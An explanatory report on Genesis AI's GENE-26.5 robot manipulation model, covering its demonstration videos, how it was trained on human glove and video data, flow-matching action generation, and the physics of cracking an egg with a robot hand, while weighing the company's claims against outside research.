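# The GENE-26.5 robot demonstrations: cooking, egg cracking, pipetting, Rubik's Cube and piano

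## What Genesis AI showed in May 2026

GENE-26.5 is a robot foundation model, a large neural network that learns from broad data and turns camera images, touch and instructions into robot movements. The robotics company Genesis AI released it in May 2026, along with videos in which two robot arms with humanlike hands cook eggs, fill a test tube, solve a Rubik's Cube, tape cables into a bundle and play the piano. These are all manipulation tasks, which involve changing the physical world by touching, gripping and moving objects. The company says the robots worked without anyone steering them.

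Zhou Xian, the chief executive, and Théophile Gervet, a former research scientist at the French AI company Mistral AI, founded Genesis AI in 2024. Dina (2026) reported in *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* that the company works from Paris and San Carlos, California, and builds its own model, hardware and simulator. It had raised $105 million by the time of the videos. In November 2026 it announced another $500 million, and by then it was testing a small number of complete robots with customers, according to Marchandon and Sterling (2026) in *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation*.

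Genesis AI's press release, *GENE 26.5* (2026), is dated 6 May, but the company posted it on its website on 7 May. It published a much longer technical post, Genesis AI's *GENE-26.5* (2026), the same day. Most of what outsiders know about the demonstrations comes from this post, which includes video clips with captions ending in "Autonomous 1x speed". The number in the name stands for the month of release, May 2026. Genesis AI sometimes uses the name for the neural network alone and sometimes for the whole system, including the data collection and the software that drives the motors.

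### The tasks

Genesis AI counted seven activities in its press release. Its technical post has nine clips because the company filmed the smoothie's straw separately and recorded two piano pieces.

| Clip | What the robot had to do |
|---|---|
| Cooking | Work through more than 20 steps in about four minutes: crack an egg with one hand, cut up a tomato, and use a towel, salt mill, whisk, knife, spatula and frying pan |
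| Lab pipetting | Pick up a pipette, fit a tip, move liquid from a beaker to a tube, eject the tip, screw on the cap, open a centrifuge and load the tube |
| Rubik's Cube | Turn the cube's faces in mid-air with two hands, following moves from a separate solving program |
| Smoothie | Follow instructions in words to make a drink from raw ingredients, some of them solid, some soft, some liquid |
| Straw flip | Handle a straw and its thin plastic cover, then turn the straw the right way round inside one hand |
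| Grasping four objects | Hold four objects of different sizes in one hand at the same time, then sort them into bins |
| Wire harnessing | Bundle loose cables, hang them on stands and wrap them in tape |
| Piano, *Ferris Wheel* | Play an excerpt, as a test of fast and accurate finger control |
| Piano, *Rush E* | The same test with a second piece |

One model with a single set of weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, ran every demonstration except the piano, for which Genesis AI trained a separate controller.

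### What "Autonomous 1x speed" means

The part of an autonomous robot that does the steering is its policy. This is the trained function that chooses the next movement from what the robot senses. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, writes it as a conditional probability:

$$p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l)$$

Here *o* is the observation at time *t*, which consists of camera images and the robot's sensed joint positions, *l* is an optional instruction in words, and *a* is the sequence of the next *k* actions. Given the observation and any instruction, the policy predicts a range of possible action sequences with a probability for each, since there is usually more than one good way to pick up a tomato. The robot carries out part of a sequence, takes a new observation, and the policy predicts again.

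In teleoperation, a person does this job by watching the robot, often from a distance, and steering its arms and hands live. Roboticists use teleoperation mainly to produce training data, and it takes some organising. Vivian Sun, a vice president at Genesis AI, complained in TechRadar's *A robot hand wiping some egg off its fingers with a towel* that "you have to stage the setup, hire the people". Sun was arguing for the sensor gloves that Genesis AI uses instead, and had a commercial reason to stress the drawbacks of teleoperation, but the description is fair.

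*LocoPilot* (2026) describes a teleoperation system for a mobile robot. A person first steered the robot through a task while the system recorded everything. The researchers then trained a model on those recordings and let it replace the person. The model sent the same kind of command, at the same rate, through the same connection, and nothing on the robot's side of the connection changed. Teleoperation and autonomous operation can look much alike on film, which is why companies label their clips and why a missing label matters. Rivière and Denain came across a plant-watering video from another company, 1X, that did not appear to be autonomous when they surveyed robot capabilities for the research institute Epoch AI (*Where Autonomy Works*, 2026).

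Rivière and Denain count a robot as autonomous if it can perceive its surroundings, make decisions and act without human control. This definition covers only how the robot operates during filming. A robot can meet it regardless of how long the company trained it for the task, and even if it gets help from other software, such as the program that works out the moves for the Rubik's Cube.

"1x speed" is an even narrower claim, meaning only that the video plays at the speed at which it was recorded. Robot videos often run fast, and Rivière and Denain found demonstrations of bedroom tidying sped up as much as tenfold. But a robot can still be slow in a video that plays at normal speed. Genesis AI itself put its robots at roughly 60 to 70% of human speed, according to Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control*. A viewer also can't learn from either half of the label how many attempts the company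 filmed to get the one it published.

Training usually happens in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large and mixed body of data. In fine-tuning, engineers train that general model further on a small amount of data from one task. A robot that does a task without any training on that task does it zero-shot, and this is where Genesis AI would like to end up: a customer unpacks the robot, describes the job, and the robot starts work. The clips are not examples of it. In the technical post the company lists the demonstrated tasks among those that it kept out of pre-training and then fine-tuned the model to perform. (It also writes that one model with shared weights ran them all. The two statements fit together if engineers fine-tuned a single copy on recordings of every task, but the post leaves that unclear.)

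So the robot in the cooking clip had already been trained to make an omelette. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations likewise show robots after fine-tuning on specific tasks in specific settings. They advise assuming that a robot cannot handle new objects or new rooms unless its makers have explicitly shown that it can.

A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a mechanism can move. A simple gripper that only opens and closes has one. Genesis Hand 1.0, which Genesis AI announced alongside the model, is the size of a human hand and has 20 motor-driven degrees of freedom. That figure may not apply to the hands in the videos. In its technical post, the company describes Genesis Hand 1.0 as the next step in its hardware plans and writes that GENE-26.5 "currently runs on" a different platform, which it calls highly dexterous but less close to the human hand.

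### Why hands are harder than wheels or legs

Robots that travel from place to place are already in commercial use. Rivière and Denain, writing three months before the Genesis AI release, found them delivering food in several cities, carrying goods around warehouses and inspecting infrastructure. Most tasks that require a robot to handle or assemble objects were still in the laboratory. The main exception was warehouse picking, where the task is simple and the operator can design the surroundings to suit the robot.

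Genesis AI attributes this to the role of contact. A navigating robot divides the world into obstacles and free space and tries to touch nothing. A walking robot touches the ground only for support. The ground stays still, the steps repeat, and the robot can often recover from a bad step with the next one. In manipulation, contact is the task itself. A hand cracking an egg has to press hard enough to hold the shell and break it at the right moment without crushing it earlier, and without knowing exactly how heavy, slippery or stiff the egg is. Each movement also changes the object, so the next one has to start from that changed state.

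Manipulation also requires more precision than navigation. Rivière and Denain write that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. For the finer tasks in the videos, the margin is a few millimetres. They add that results from simulation carry over to real robots more reliably in navigation, partly because there are no contact forces to get right. Genesis AI sells manipulation, so it has an interest in calling it the central problem of robotics. Its account of why manipulation is difficult is more credible because Rivière and Denain, who are outside researchers, arrived at much the same one.

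Longer tasks are also harder to complete without a failure. If a robot needs 20 steps to cook a meal, and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing them all without a failure is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Nearly one meal in five would include a failed step.

The success rate on a real task can be lower than this calculation suggests, because the steps are not independent. A robot may pick up a pipette but hold it at a slight angle, which makes the tip harder to fit, and a badly seated tip makes it harder to draw up the liquid. Small errors like these carry over into later steps even when every step so far would count as a success. A robot that detects and corrects them can do better than the simple calculation suggests, which is one reason roboticists care so much about recovery.

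### How the company chose its tasks

Genesis AI picked tasks that are hard for a robot in different ways, and it describes those difficulties using five properties, or "axes". The clips paired with the properties below are only illustrations, since most of the tasks involve several properties at once.

Spatial precision is how accurately the robot must place a contact, an object or a tool. The clearest example is the lab clip, in which the robot screws a cap one centimetre wide onto a tube. Temporal composition concerns the timing and speed of movements. To play the piano correctly, the robot must press the right key at the right moment.

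The next two properties are contact richness and contact coordination. Contact richness is how many contacts there are at one time and how much they differ. When the robot picks up four objects with one hand, it uses four different types of grasp and has to keep hold of the objects it already has while it reaches for more. Contact coordination is how closely the contacts have to work together. A Rubik's Cube is a single object, but some fingers across the two hands must hold it steady while others turn a layer. If they mistime their movements, the cube slips or the layer stops short.

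The last property is tool use, which the company defines to include using a tool in ways its maker did not intend. In the cooking clip, for example, the robot cuts the tomato with a knife, then braces the same knife against the cutting board and uses it to move the diced pieces.

The five properties are a good guide to what is difficult in each clip, and they explain why a company would have a robot handle a toy puzzle and a drinking straw. They do not show how often the robot succeeds. Genesis AI also wrote the list and chose the tasks itself, so the properties cannot readily be used to compare its robots with those of other companies.

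### "Human-level" and "near-human level"

In its press release, Genesis AI presented GENE-26.5 as the first model with which robots reach "human-level physical manipulation". It said the robots mastered their tasks "with human-level control and accuracy" and played the piano "at a human level". Zhou went further, saying that robots could now do work that had until then needed human hands, and do it "reliably, at scale". The press release gives no success rate to support the word "reliably". The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026) put the human-level phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to the company as a claim.

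In the technical post, the company mostly uses the same phrase to describe a goal. It writes of pushing manipulation "towards human-level capability", and the heading over the demonstrations refers to a "near-human level". The conclusion calls GENE-26.5 "an early but important step" and "just a beginning". Both texts went online on the same day, so the difference probably has more to do with their readers, engineers for the technical post and journalists for the other text, than with a change of mind.

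The post also describes what human-level manipulation would involve. The robot would push with one finger, pinch with two, steady an object with three, turn it with four, grip with the whole hand, reach further with a tool and pass things from hand to hand, combining these moves "on the fly". Many of them appear in the clips. But combining them on the fly requires a robot to pick the right move for a job it has not practised, and Genesis AI had fine-tuned its model for the tasks it filmed. The technical post's wording fits the videos better than the press release's does.

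## How human movements became robot skills

GENE-26.5 learned mostly from recordings of people's hands at work, and much less from recordings of robots. The account below uses one step of the lab clip, screwing the cap onto a tube, as an example of how a skill gets from a person to the robot. Genesis AI has not published a training history for any single skill, so the account applies the company's general method to this one.

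The company records people wearing sensor gloves or head-mounted cameras while they work, adds videos from the internet, and pre-trains the model on the whole collection. The tasks shown in the demonstrations were not part of this data, so at this stage the model can learn only more general things, such as how fingers close around small objects, how a wrist turns, and what usually happens next when someone is holding a lid. To teach it a specific task, such as screwing on a cap, engineers then fine-tune it on a small number of recordings of the robot itself doing that task, so that it learns how this robot's hands respond to commands. The robot then completes the task alone, with the model as its policy.

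Genesis AI does not say how it made the robot recordings, but it writes that its approach frees the model from relying "exclusively on robot-specific teleoperation signals". The word "exclusively" suggests that people steered the robots remotely for at least some of the training.

### The embodiment gap

A robot cannot simply replay a recording of a human hand. The robot's thumb may sit at a different angle or its fingers may be longer, so a movement that brings a person's fingertips together on a cap may leave the robot's fingertips a centimetre apart. Roboticists call this mismatch the embodiment gap. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field, divides the gap into five parts: hands differ in shape and joints; the same recorded number can mean different things as a command to different hands; the cameras and touch sensors register different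 things; motors have their own strength, stiffness and friction; and a robot reacts with delays that a person does not have.

The usual remedy is retargeting, which converts human hand positions into joint commands for a particular robot. Pei cites a systematic comparison's conclusion that no retargeting method can fully reproduce human motion, because human and robot mechanics differ.

Teleoperation avoids the problem, since the recording contains the robot's own commands. But the number of robots running limits how much data it produces, and the operators do not touch the objects, so their recordings miss much of how people use contact. In a talk posted on Dailymotion in June 2026, a Genesis AI speaker complained that a person steering a robot through a plastic exoskeleton cannot feel what the robot feels. The speaker also objected to having people work with robot-style grippers on their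 hands, as other researchers do, because a mechanic or a cook can't do their job that way.

### Gloves, head cameras and internet video

Genesis AI therefore collects three kinds of human data, which differ mainly in how much they show about the hand and how easily the company can get more.

| Source | What it contains | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor glove | Measured finger positions and touch, along with camera images | Precise movements, including the contacts | Somebody has to wear the hardware |
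| Head-mounted camera | The wearer's view, from which software estimates the hand's position | Natural work in many different places, at low cost | Fingers disappear behind objects, and there is no touch |
| Internet video | People at work, usually filmed from outside | Enormous quantity and variety | No measured movements or forces, and a viewpoint unlike the robot's |

The glove and head camera can record work that people would be doing anyway. In Tech Edition's *Genesis AI showcases lifelike robot hands capable of complex everyday tasks*, Vivian Sun gave the example of jet engine repair, which a company could hardly recreate in a training centre. Dina wrote in November 2026, citing TechCrunch, that more than 100 workers around the world were wearing the gloves and headset cameras.

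Researchers have some evidence of how useful the different data sources are. The developers of Liber-0, another robot model, reported that 10,000 hours of glove data gave better results than two million hours of web video when they fine-tuned both versions in the same way. Pei notes that this result comes from a company blog without public code. It is consistent with results from EgoEngine, an academic project, where training directly on human video gave a success rate of 0.03 and training on video carefully converted into robot movements and images gave 0.51.

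Genesis AI and its partners had collected over 200,000 hours "across these modalities" by May 2026. A hundred people each recording 2,000 hours a year would take a year to produce that much. The company was only about two years old and had just over 100 wearers in November, so video probably made up a large part of the total, but Genesis AI has not published a breakdown. The breakdown matters a great deal if Liber-0's developers are right that an hour of glove data is worth hundreds of hours of web video.

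The total is large for the field, though not the largest. AgiBot World, a well-known dataset that people recorded by steering 100 robots, has 2,976 hours. According to press reports, the robotics company Generalist has more than 500,000 hours from wearable devices. In the June talk, the Genesis AI speaker set the target at tens of millions of hours.

### The glove

The glove has to measure where the fingers are and what they touch. Genesis AI tracks finger position with what it calls EMF-based (electromagnetic field) tracking. In such gloves, sensors on the fingers measure a weak magnetic field from a nearby source, and software calculates each finger's position from the readings. The method needs no line of sight, so it still works when the fingers are inside a bowl or behind a tube. According to Pei, commercial electromagnetic gloves track 25 joints 120 times a second.

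They also lose accuracy near metal and motors. This weakness matters for Genesis AI because it wants to record people using frying pans, knives and centrifuges. The company has not published tracking errors for its own glove under those conditions.

The company also says that touch sensors densely cover the hand, but it doesn't give the number of sensing points. The case for including them is fairly strong. In RealDexUMI, a project that recorded people wearing the same hand that the robot later used, the trained robot succeeded in 88.75% of attempts over eight tasks with touch sensing and 70% without it. The harder problem is that readings from one touch sensor are of little use with another. Pei advises using the same sensor for recording and for the robot. Genesis AI seems to have planned for this, since it writes that human and robot hands can share the glove's interface. It does not say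 whether the hands in the clips had touch sensors.

Genesis AI said in its press release that the glove's hardware costs a hundredth as much as "typical options" and that, in internal testing, the glove collected data up to five times as efficiently as teleoperation.

The first claim, a hundredfold saving, is believable if it compares the gloves with a complete teleoperation setup, because a person with gloves needs no robot. It would be wrong as a comparison with other gloves. Popa (2026), in *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race*, put the price of the gloves at $300, and a hundred times that is $30,000. Pei's example of a low-cost teleoperation setup comes close at $28,000, with $16,000 for robot arms, $7,000 for steering equipment and $5,000 for robot hands. Other gloves cost far less than $30,000, and Pei gives $5,000 to $6,300 for a pair of electromagnetic research gloves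 and about $200 for the gloves of a competitor, Sunday.

Genesis AI's claim of "up to" a fivefold gain in "efficiency" is easier to accept. In tests by two academic projects, wearable devices were 4.6 times as fast as teleoperation (DexWild) and 2.4 to 8 times as fast (DEXOP). However, Genesis AI has not defined "efficiency", and "up to" means that fivefold is its best result rather than its usual one.

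### Genesis Hand 1.0 and the hands in the videos

Genesis AI wants to close the embodiment gap with hardware, by building a robot hand similar enough to a human hand that human movements already fit it. Its Genesis Hand 1.0 is the size of a human hand and has 20 active degrees of freedom. Soft material covers the palm and fingers, so objects press into them somewhat as they press into skin. The motors drive the joints directly, and pushing on a finger can turn its motors backwards, so the finger can give way when it meets something hard.

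Genesis AI describes the plan as a 1:1:1 match between the glove, the wearer's hand and the robot's hand. If a person bends their index finger by 30 degrees, the robot's index finger can do the same without elaborate retargeting. The company calls this transfer "near-lossless".

This would deal with the first of Pei's five parts and most of the second. It would not make the motors as strong as human muscles or put the robot's cameras where a person's eyes are. The delays depend on the rest of the machine, and Genesis AI also replaced the arms' controller to reduce them. The basic idea does have outside support. Liber-0's developers trained two robots on the same glove data, and the one with a more human-like wrist and camera positions scored 28.3 points higher on average than the other, a conventional arm. Whether robots need humanlike hands is a separate dispute. Pei cites a review of 125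 papers that found no benefit from them for moving objects within the hand, but notes that learning from human data is a narrower question.

It is less clear which hand viewers saw in May. Much of the press took it to be the company's own. TechCrunch wrote that the video showed hands the company "has designed in-house", according to AIChief's republished version of the article, *Khosla-backed robotics startup Genesis AI has gone full-stack, demo shows*. The Robot Report covered the company's announcement of a proprietary hand next to pictures of the demonstrations. The press release encourages this reading. In it, Genesis AI introduced the model and the hand together and wrote that its hardware "exactly matches the human hand".

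The technical post suggests otherwise. It describes Genesis Hand 1.0 as upcoming and says the model runs on another platform, whose maker Genesis AI does not name.

The post deserves more weight because it is the only one of these texts that distinguishes the new hand from the one in use, and because the admission is unflattering to the company. The filmed hands were therefore probably not Genesis Hand 1.0, though no public evidence settles the matter. They could have been an earlier design of the company's own, in which case TechCrunch was also right, or another manufacturer's product. The company did buy its robot arms from a supplier. The number of joints would not identify the hands, since Pei lists several commercial ones with 20 active degrees of freedom, including the Wuji Hand. In the June talk, the speaker showed the clips and then described the hand with 20 degrees of freedom, but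 never said it was the one on screen.

The clips are therefore poor evidence for the one-to-one match. If the filmed hands fitted human movements less well, the model handled a larger gap than Genesis AI eventually wants it to face. That reflects well on the model, but the benefit of the new hand was still a prediction in May 2026.

### Turning noise into a movement

The model next has to learn from the recordings how to produce movements of its own. Training it to minimise the squared error between its predicted movement and the recorded one goes wrong when there are several good movements. Suppose a bottle stands between the robot's hand and the cap, and people reached around it 10 cm to the left in half of the recordings and 10 cm to the right in the other half. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 0 cm, so the robot drives its hand into the bottle.

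Genesis AI uses flow matching, a method that is also common in image generation. The network starts from random numbers, or noise, and learns in which direction to push them so that they turn into a movement. For each training example, the computer takes a recorded movement *a*, draws noise *z* of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z + \tau\,a$$

The number τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recorded movement. It measures progress from one to the other and has nothing to do with time on a clock. The mixture moves along a straight line, and its direction is always *a − z*. The network *v* receives the mixture, the value of τ, the observation *o* and the instruction *l*, and has to guess this direction. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average squared error as small as possible:

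$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, o, l) - (a - z) \big\|^2$$

If the recorded reach is +10 cm to the right, the noise is +4 cm and τ is 0.5, the network receives +7 cm and should output +6 cm. This is the textbook form of the method. Genesis AI has not published the exact version it uses.

To produce a new movement, the robot's computer draws fresh noise and adjusts it in small steps. Each step adds the network's predicted direction multiplied by the step size. The table follows the bottle example through four steps of 0.25, starting from noise of +4 cm. It assumes a network that has learned the ideal answer and noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

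| τ | Position before the step | Predicted direction | Position after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.0 cm | −4.0 | +3.0 cm |
| 0.25 | +3.0 cm | −2.2 | +2.4 cm |
| 0.5 | +2.4 cm | +4.2 | +3.5 cm |
| 0.75 | +3.5 cm | +26.0 | +10.0 cm |

At the start, the noise doesn't indicate which way to go, so the network predicts the middle, as the simple method would. As τ grows, a position to the right of the middle is increasingly likely to have come from a recording on the right, so the prediction shifts to that side. In the same way, a start at −4 cm ends at −10 cm. The random starting point therefore determines which of the two good movements the robot makes, and over many attempts it uses both about equally often.

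With only four steps, a start at +0.5 cm would end at +5 cm, which may still hit the bottle. Taking more, smaller steps corrects this.

Describing a real movement takes many numbers, such as 2,000 for two hands with 20 joints each over 50 moments in time. The network pushes them all at once, which matters in a two-handed task because both hands should follow the same way of holding the tube.

### Learning from incomplete recordings

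The example covered only movements, but Genesis AI applies the method to language, images, the position of the hand or robot, touch and commands all at once. But hardly any recording contains all five. Head-camera footage has no touch data, internet video lacks both touch data and measured hand positions, and only robot recordings include commands to the motors.

The company writes that the model can train on such partial data and fill in the missing parts by denoising, the same step-by-step procedure as above. It does not describe the details. A common solution is to put noise in place of a missing part and leave that part out of the error. If *mᵢ* is 1 when part *i* is present and 0 when it is missing, the training formula becomes:

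$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\sum_i m_i \,\big\| v_{\theta,i} - (a_i - z_i) \big\|^2$$

A head-camera recording of someone closing a jar would then improve the model's predictions of images and hand positions but would not affect its predictions of touch. A glove recording of a similar action would provide the touch data.

When the robot runs, the model holds the known inputs fixed, such as the current camera images and the instruction, and generates the unknown parts starting from noise. If the commands are unknown, the model acts as a policy. If engineers supply the commands and leave the future images unknown, it acts as a simulator and predicts those images. If they supply the situations before and after a movement, it works out the action in between, which roboticists call inverse dynamics. Genesis AI lists all three as uses of the same model.

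Human data can't fully replace robot data, because internet video contains no motor commands. Pei reports that UniDex, a project on training different robot hands, had almost no success without robot data and estimated that two human demonstrations were worth about one robot demonstration. DexWild got worse results with a 5:1 ratio of human to robot data than with 2:1.

That finding may not carry over to Genesis AI, even though the company has 200,000 hours of mostly human data and only about an hour of robot data per skill. The DexWild team mixed the two kinds of data in one round of training, whereas Genesis AI uses them one after the other. EgoScale is a closer parallel. Its researchers pre-trained a model on 20,854 hours of head-camera video, then used about 50 hours of human recordings matched to the robot and 4 hours from the robot itself. Average success was 54% higher than for a model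 without pre-training. So the sequence Genesis AI describes has worked elsewhere, though with an extra stage of matched human data in the middle.

### How much data one skill needed

Genesis AI writes in its technical post that most of the difficult skills in the demonstrations needed less than one hour of robot data each, and that skills shorter than 20 seconds needed fewer than 200 episodes, or recorded attempts. The two limits roughly agree, since 200 attempts of 20 seconds come to about 67 minutes.

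Zhou described the mixture differently in a Business Insider interview reported by Notebookcheck. By that account, a 30-second skill took a few hours of human data and less than half an hour of robot data. Half an hour is enough for 60 attempts of that length. If "a few hours" means three, people would have performed the skill another 360 times.

The figures for robot data are compatible, as both are upper limits and may refer to different skills. The company also tested the model on simpler tasks with 20 to 30 minutes of data each, which is close to Zhou's number. The difference in the human data is more important. Going by the interview, most of the practice a skill required is missing from the hour of recordings described in the technical post, though a reader of the post could easily conclude that the hour was all of it.

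A skill is also much smaller than a task. If each of the 20-odd steps in the cooking clip counted as a skill and needed close to an hour of robot data, the omelette would have needed about 20 hours. Recording an hour of data also takes more than an hour if someone has to unscrew a tube's cap and put the tube back after every attempt.

These amounts are still small next to the pre-training data, and Genesis AI credits the pre-training for keeping them small. In its tests, models pre-trained on more data adapted faster, needed fewer new recordings and ended up performing better. EgoScale found a similar effect. Average task completion on its robot rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as the human data increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

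Genesis AI has not published how much data it used for each clip. The text of its technical post also does not include the model's size or the names of any existing language and video models the company built it on. Without these details, a laboratory that wanted the robot to close a different kind of tube could not estimate how many new recordings it would need.

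## Cooking a meal and cracking an egg with one hand

In the cooking clip, the robot has to complete more than 20 small steps in a row, and a mistake in almost any of them can spoil the meal. Gervet chose it as his favourite demonstration for that reason in the TechCrunch article that AIChief republished. In Fox News' *New AI brain lets robots move like humans*, he described the task as a 20-step process for making "a full omelet from start to finish". His co-founder, Zhou, gave success rates for the individual steps that are lower than the video suggests, with the robot cracking the egg properly only about half the time.

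### From the egg to the pan

Genesis AI has not published a list of the steps. Its technical post names six tools and describes three moments: cracking the egg, cutting the tomato and moving the diced pieces. TechRadar adds a fourth, in which the robot wipes egg yolk off its fingers, and a still in the Fox News article shows a robot pouring eggs into a pan. The table lists these in the usual order for an omelette, but the middle steps may have gone differently, since a cook can dice the tomato before or after beating the egg.

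| Stage | What the robot does | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | Cracks it with one hand | The shell is stiff and brittle, and the contents are liquid |
| Towel | Wipes yolk off its fingers | Cloth changes shape with every touch |
| Salt mill | Adds salt | One part has to turn while the other stays still |
| Whisk | Beats the egg | The movement is fast, and a light bowl slides |
| Tomato and knife | Turns the tomato with one hand and cuts with the other | The tomato changes shape with every cut |
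| Knife again | Moves the diced pieces | The pieces are wet and loose |
| Frying pan | Pours in the egg | Liquid runs wherever the bowl tips it |
| Spatula | Works the egg in the pan | The egg goes on cooking while the robot moves |

These stages add up to more than 20 steps if handling the tools counts, and each step takes 12 seconds on average. Picking up and putting down six tools accounts for 12 steps, so many of the steps are probably ordinary grasping, which is much easier than cracking an egg.

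Lance Ulanoff, who watched the video for TechRadar, wrote that seeing the robot wipe its fingers made him forget for a second that he was looking at robot hands. The wiping is also practical, because raw egg makes fingertips slippery and the robot has to grip another tool next. The video doesn't show whether the robot wiped its fingers because it detected yolk on them. The people who recorded the task probably wiped their own fingers after cracking an egg, and a model that had learned this sequence might reach for the towel whether or not it detected yolk. A simple test would be to see if the robot still wipes its fingers when the egg leaves them clean.

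Genesis AI calls the setting "unsimplified", which is fair for the ingredients, since the robot starts with an egg in its shell and an uncut tomato. According to Rivière and Denain, people had already peeled and cut the food in demonstrations of Zippy, a cooking robot that professional chefs use. But the technical post does not mention who laid out the kitchen, whether the tools were in the same places every time, or who turned on the heat.

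### Cutting the tomato and moving the pieces

To dice a tomato, a cook makes a row of parallel cuts and then another row at right angles, turning either the knife or the tomato in between. Turning the tomato is usually easier for a robot, because the arm with the knife can keep repeating a stroke that suits its joints.

The post describes one hand reorienting the tomato while the other cuts. The moving blade pushes the tomato down and drags it along the board, so the holding hand has to push back hard enough to keep it still without squashing the flesh. To turn the tomato, that hand has to loosen its grip, move its fingers and take hold again while the knife is out of the way. If there are already cuts in the tomato, the fingers must also keep the slices together.

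Each cut changes the shape of a soft object like a tomato. If the robot followed a fixed path, the tomato would soon be out of position. GENE-26.5 can adjust because it keeps taking in new camera images as it works.

The robot then moves the diced pieces off the board, a step Genesis AI calls "a representative moment". It "reorients the knife against the cutting board for support" and finishes the transfer with both hands. This may mean that the robot presses the knife against the board to turn it within its grip. Roboticists call this extrinsic dexterity, and people do it when they push a pen against a table to slide it through their fingers. Or it may mean that the robot rests the knife on the board to keep it steady while the pieces slide onto the blade. In both cases the board takes some of the load, so the fingers do not have to hold a long, thin tool at exactly the right angle by themselves.

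Carrying tomato cubes on a knife is hard because the blade is narrow and has no rim, and the wet cubes stick to it, roll off or push each other over the edge. The robot also has to move a whole pile at once. This seems to be why the step, which most people would not think of as a skill, has about the same success rate as cracking the egg.

### How much force an egg can take

David Taylor, an engineer at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out in Atlas of Science's *Cracking eggs* that it is almost impossible to break an egg by squeezing it in the palm. Once the egg has a small crack, though, it falls apart.

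Liu, Jiang and Wang (2022), in *Mechanical Design Principles of Avian Eggshells for Survivability*, worked out where this strength comes from. They pressed on half eggshells until they broke, which took 49 newtons from the outside (roughly the weight of 5 kg) but only 2.6 newtons from the inside, about a nineteenth as much. The lower force needed from the inside helps a chick hatch.

The difference comes from the dome shape. When something presses on the top of the dome, the shell bends inwards and its inner surface stretches. A first crack opens there, well before the egg breaks. It stops almost at once because the material just above it is under compression, which holds a crack shut. The shell fails only when the load is high enough to open a second crack on the outer surface, about 10 degrees away from the point of pressure. Under pressure from inside, the first crack runs straight through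 the shell. Liu and colleagues checked this explanation by drilling small holes. A hole at the site of the second crack weakened the shell a great deal, but one at the site of the first crack did not weaken it.

Poultry scientists routinely measure the strength of whole eggs, and their results vary. *Uterine transcriptome analysis reveals mRNA expression changes associated with the ultrastructure differences* reports an average of 46 newtons for eggs from 42-week-old hens and 37 newtons at 72 weeks. In the 420 eggs of *Research Note*, strength fell from about 57 newtons to 43 as the hens aged. *Exploring the potential of black soldier fly live larvae as a sustainable protein source* reports averages of 16 to 24 newtons for eggs from young hens.

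Eggs from the same flock also vary in strength. *Sea urchin waste as valuable alternative source of calcium in laying hens' diet*, a feeding trial that tested eggs around the middle, found an average breaking force of about 32 newtons at 52 weeks, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5.5. If the strengths follow a bell curve, one egg might break at 23 newtons and another at 41 without either being unusual, and the robot cannot detect which it has picked up.

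Simply holding an egg leaves a lot of room for error. A 65-gram egg weighs about 0.64 newtons. If two rubbery fingertips hold it from opposite sides with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each has to press with about 0.64 newtons, a small fraction of the force that breaks the shell. A moving hand has to grip more firmly, but a careful robot should still be able to pick up eggs repeatedly without breaking them.

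The margin is much smaller when measured as distance. The eggs from the older hens in *Uterine transcriptome analysis* had a stiffness of about 75 newtons per millimetre. If the force rises evenly, they break after being squeezed by half a millimetre. A robot that closes hard fingers to a set position could hold one egg and crush a slightly larger one. Soft fingertips absorb some of the error, as does a controller that lets the fingers give way under load.

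According to Liu and colleagues, an egg breaks more easily in the middle than at the ends. *Challenging common notions on how eggs break and the role of strength*, by Sutanto, Abu-Qbeitah and colleagues at MIT, got a different result when it tested whether eggs survive a fall better on their side or on end. MIT News' *MIT engineering students crack egg dilemma* reports that the peak force was similar in both positions, but that eggs on their side absorbed more energy and cracked less often. This result has limited bearing on cooking because, as MIT researcher Brendan Unikewicz explained in The Brighter Side of News' *Science myth cracked*, a cook puts pressure on one small spot, while a fall spreads the force across the shell. Cooks have reason to choose the middle anyway, because the egg then opens into two cups.

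### Opening the egg with one hand

In its technical post, Genesis AI credits the robot with "delicate force control and inter-finger coordination" but does not explain how it cracks the egg. People who crack eggs with one hand usually hold one half with the thumb and first two fingers and press the other half into the palm with the remaining fingers. They knock the middle against a bowl or worktop, then pull the halves apart so the contents drop out and the shell stays in the hand. A robot may use a different grip, but it also has to open the shell without dropping it.

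Cracking the shell takes little energy. For the older hens' eggs, the force and distance above work out at about 9 millijoules, which is the kinetic energy of the egg alone moving at around half a metre per second. A one-kilogram hand moving at the same speed adds well over 100 millijoules. Unless the robot stops in time or lets its wrist give way, the extra energy drives the edge of the bowl into the egg. The edge also concentrates the force on a small spot, so the shell breaks sooner than it would between flat plates.

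A robot can avoid the knock by pressing a thumb into the shell, but the force builds up until the shell breaks, and then the resistance suddenly drops. If the thumb is moving at 5 cm per second, a delay of a tenth of a second in stopping takes it 5 mm into the egg.

After the shell cracks, the robot's fingers still have to pull the halves apart hard enough to tear the membrane lining the shell, which is about a tenth of a millimetre thick. Liu and colleagues found that this membrane makes almost no difference to the force needed to break the shell. Once broken, however, shells without a membrane lost nearly all their resistance, while shells with one still carried some load because the membrane held the cracked pieces together.

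The range of safe forces becomes very narrow at this stage. The fingers now have to grip two pieces of broken shell, and a fingertip that slips through the gap presses on the inside, where even an intact half-shell broke at 2.6 newtons. The egg stays shut or dribbles over the fingers if they pull too weakly, and bits of shell end up in the bowl if they press too hard. Egg white that has already leaked out also makes everything slippery.

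One group of fingers also has to swing the upper half of the shell away while the other holds the lower half still, and neither can let go. A simple two-finger gripper can hold an egg and knock it against a bowl, but it has no other fingers to open the shell, so it would need a second gripper or a special tool. This makes one-handed cracking a good test of whether a robot benefits from a humanlike hand.

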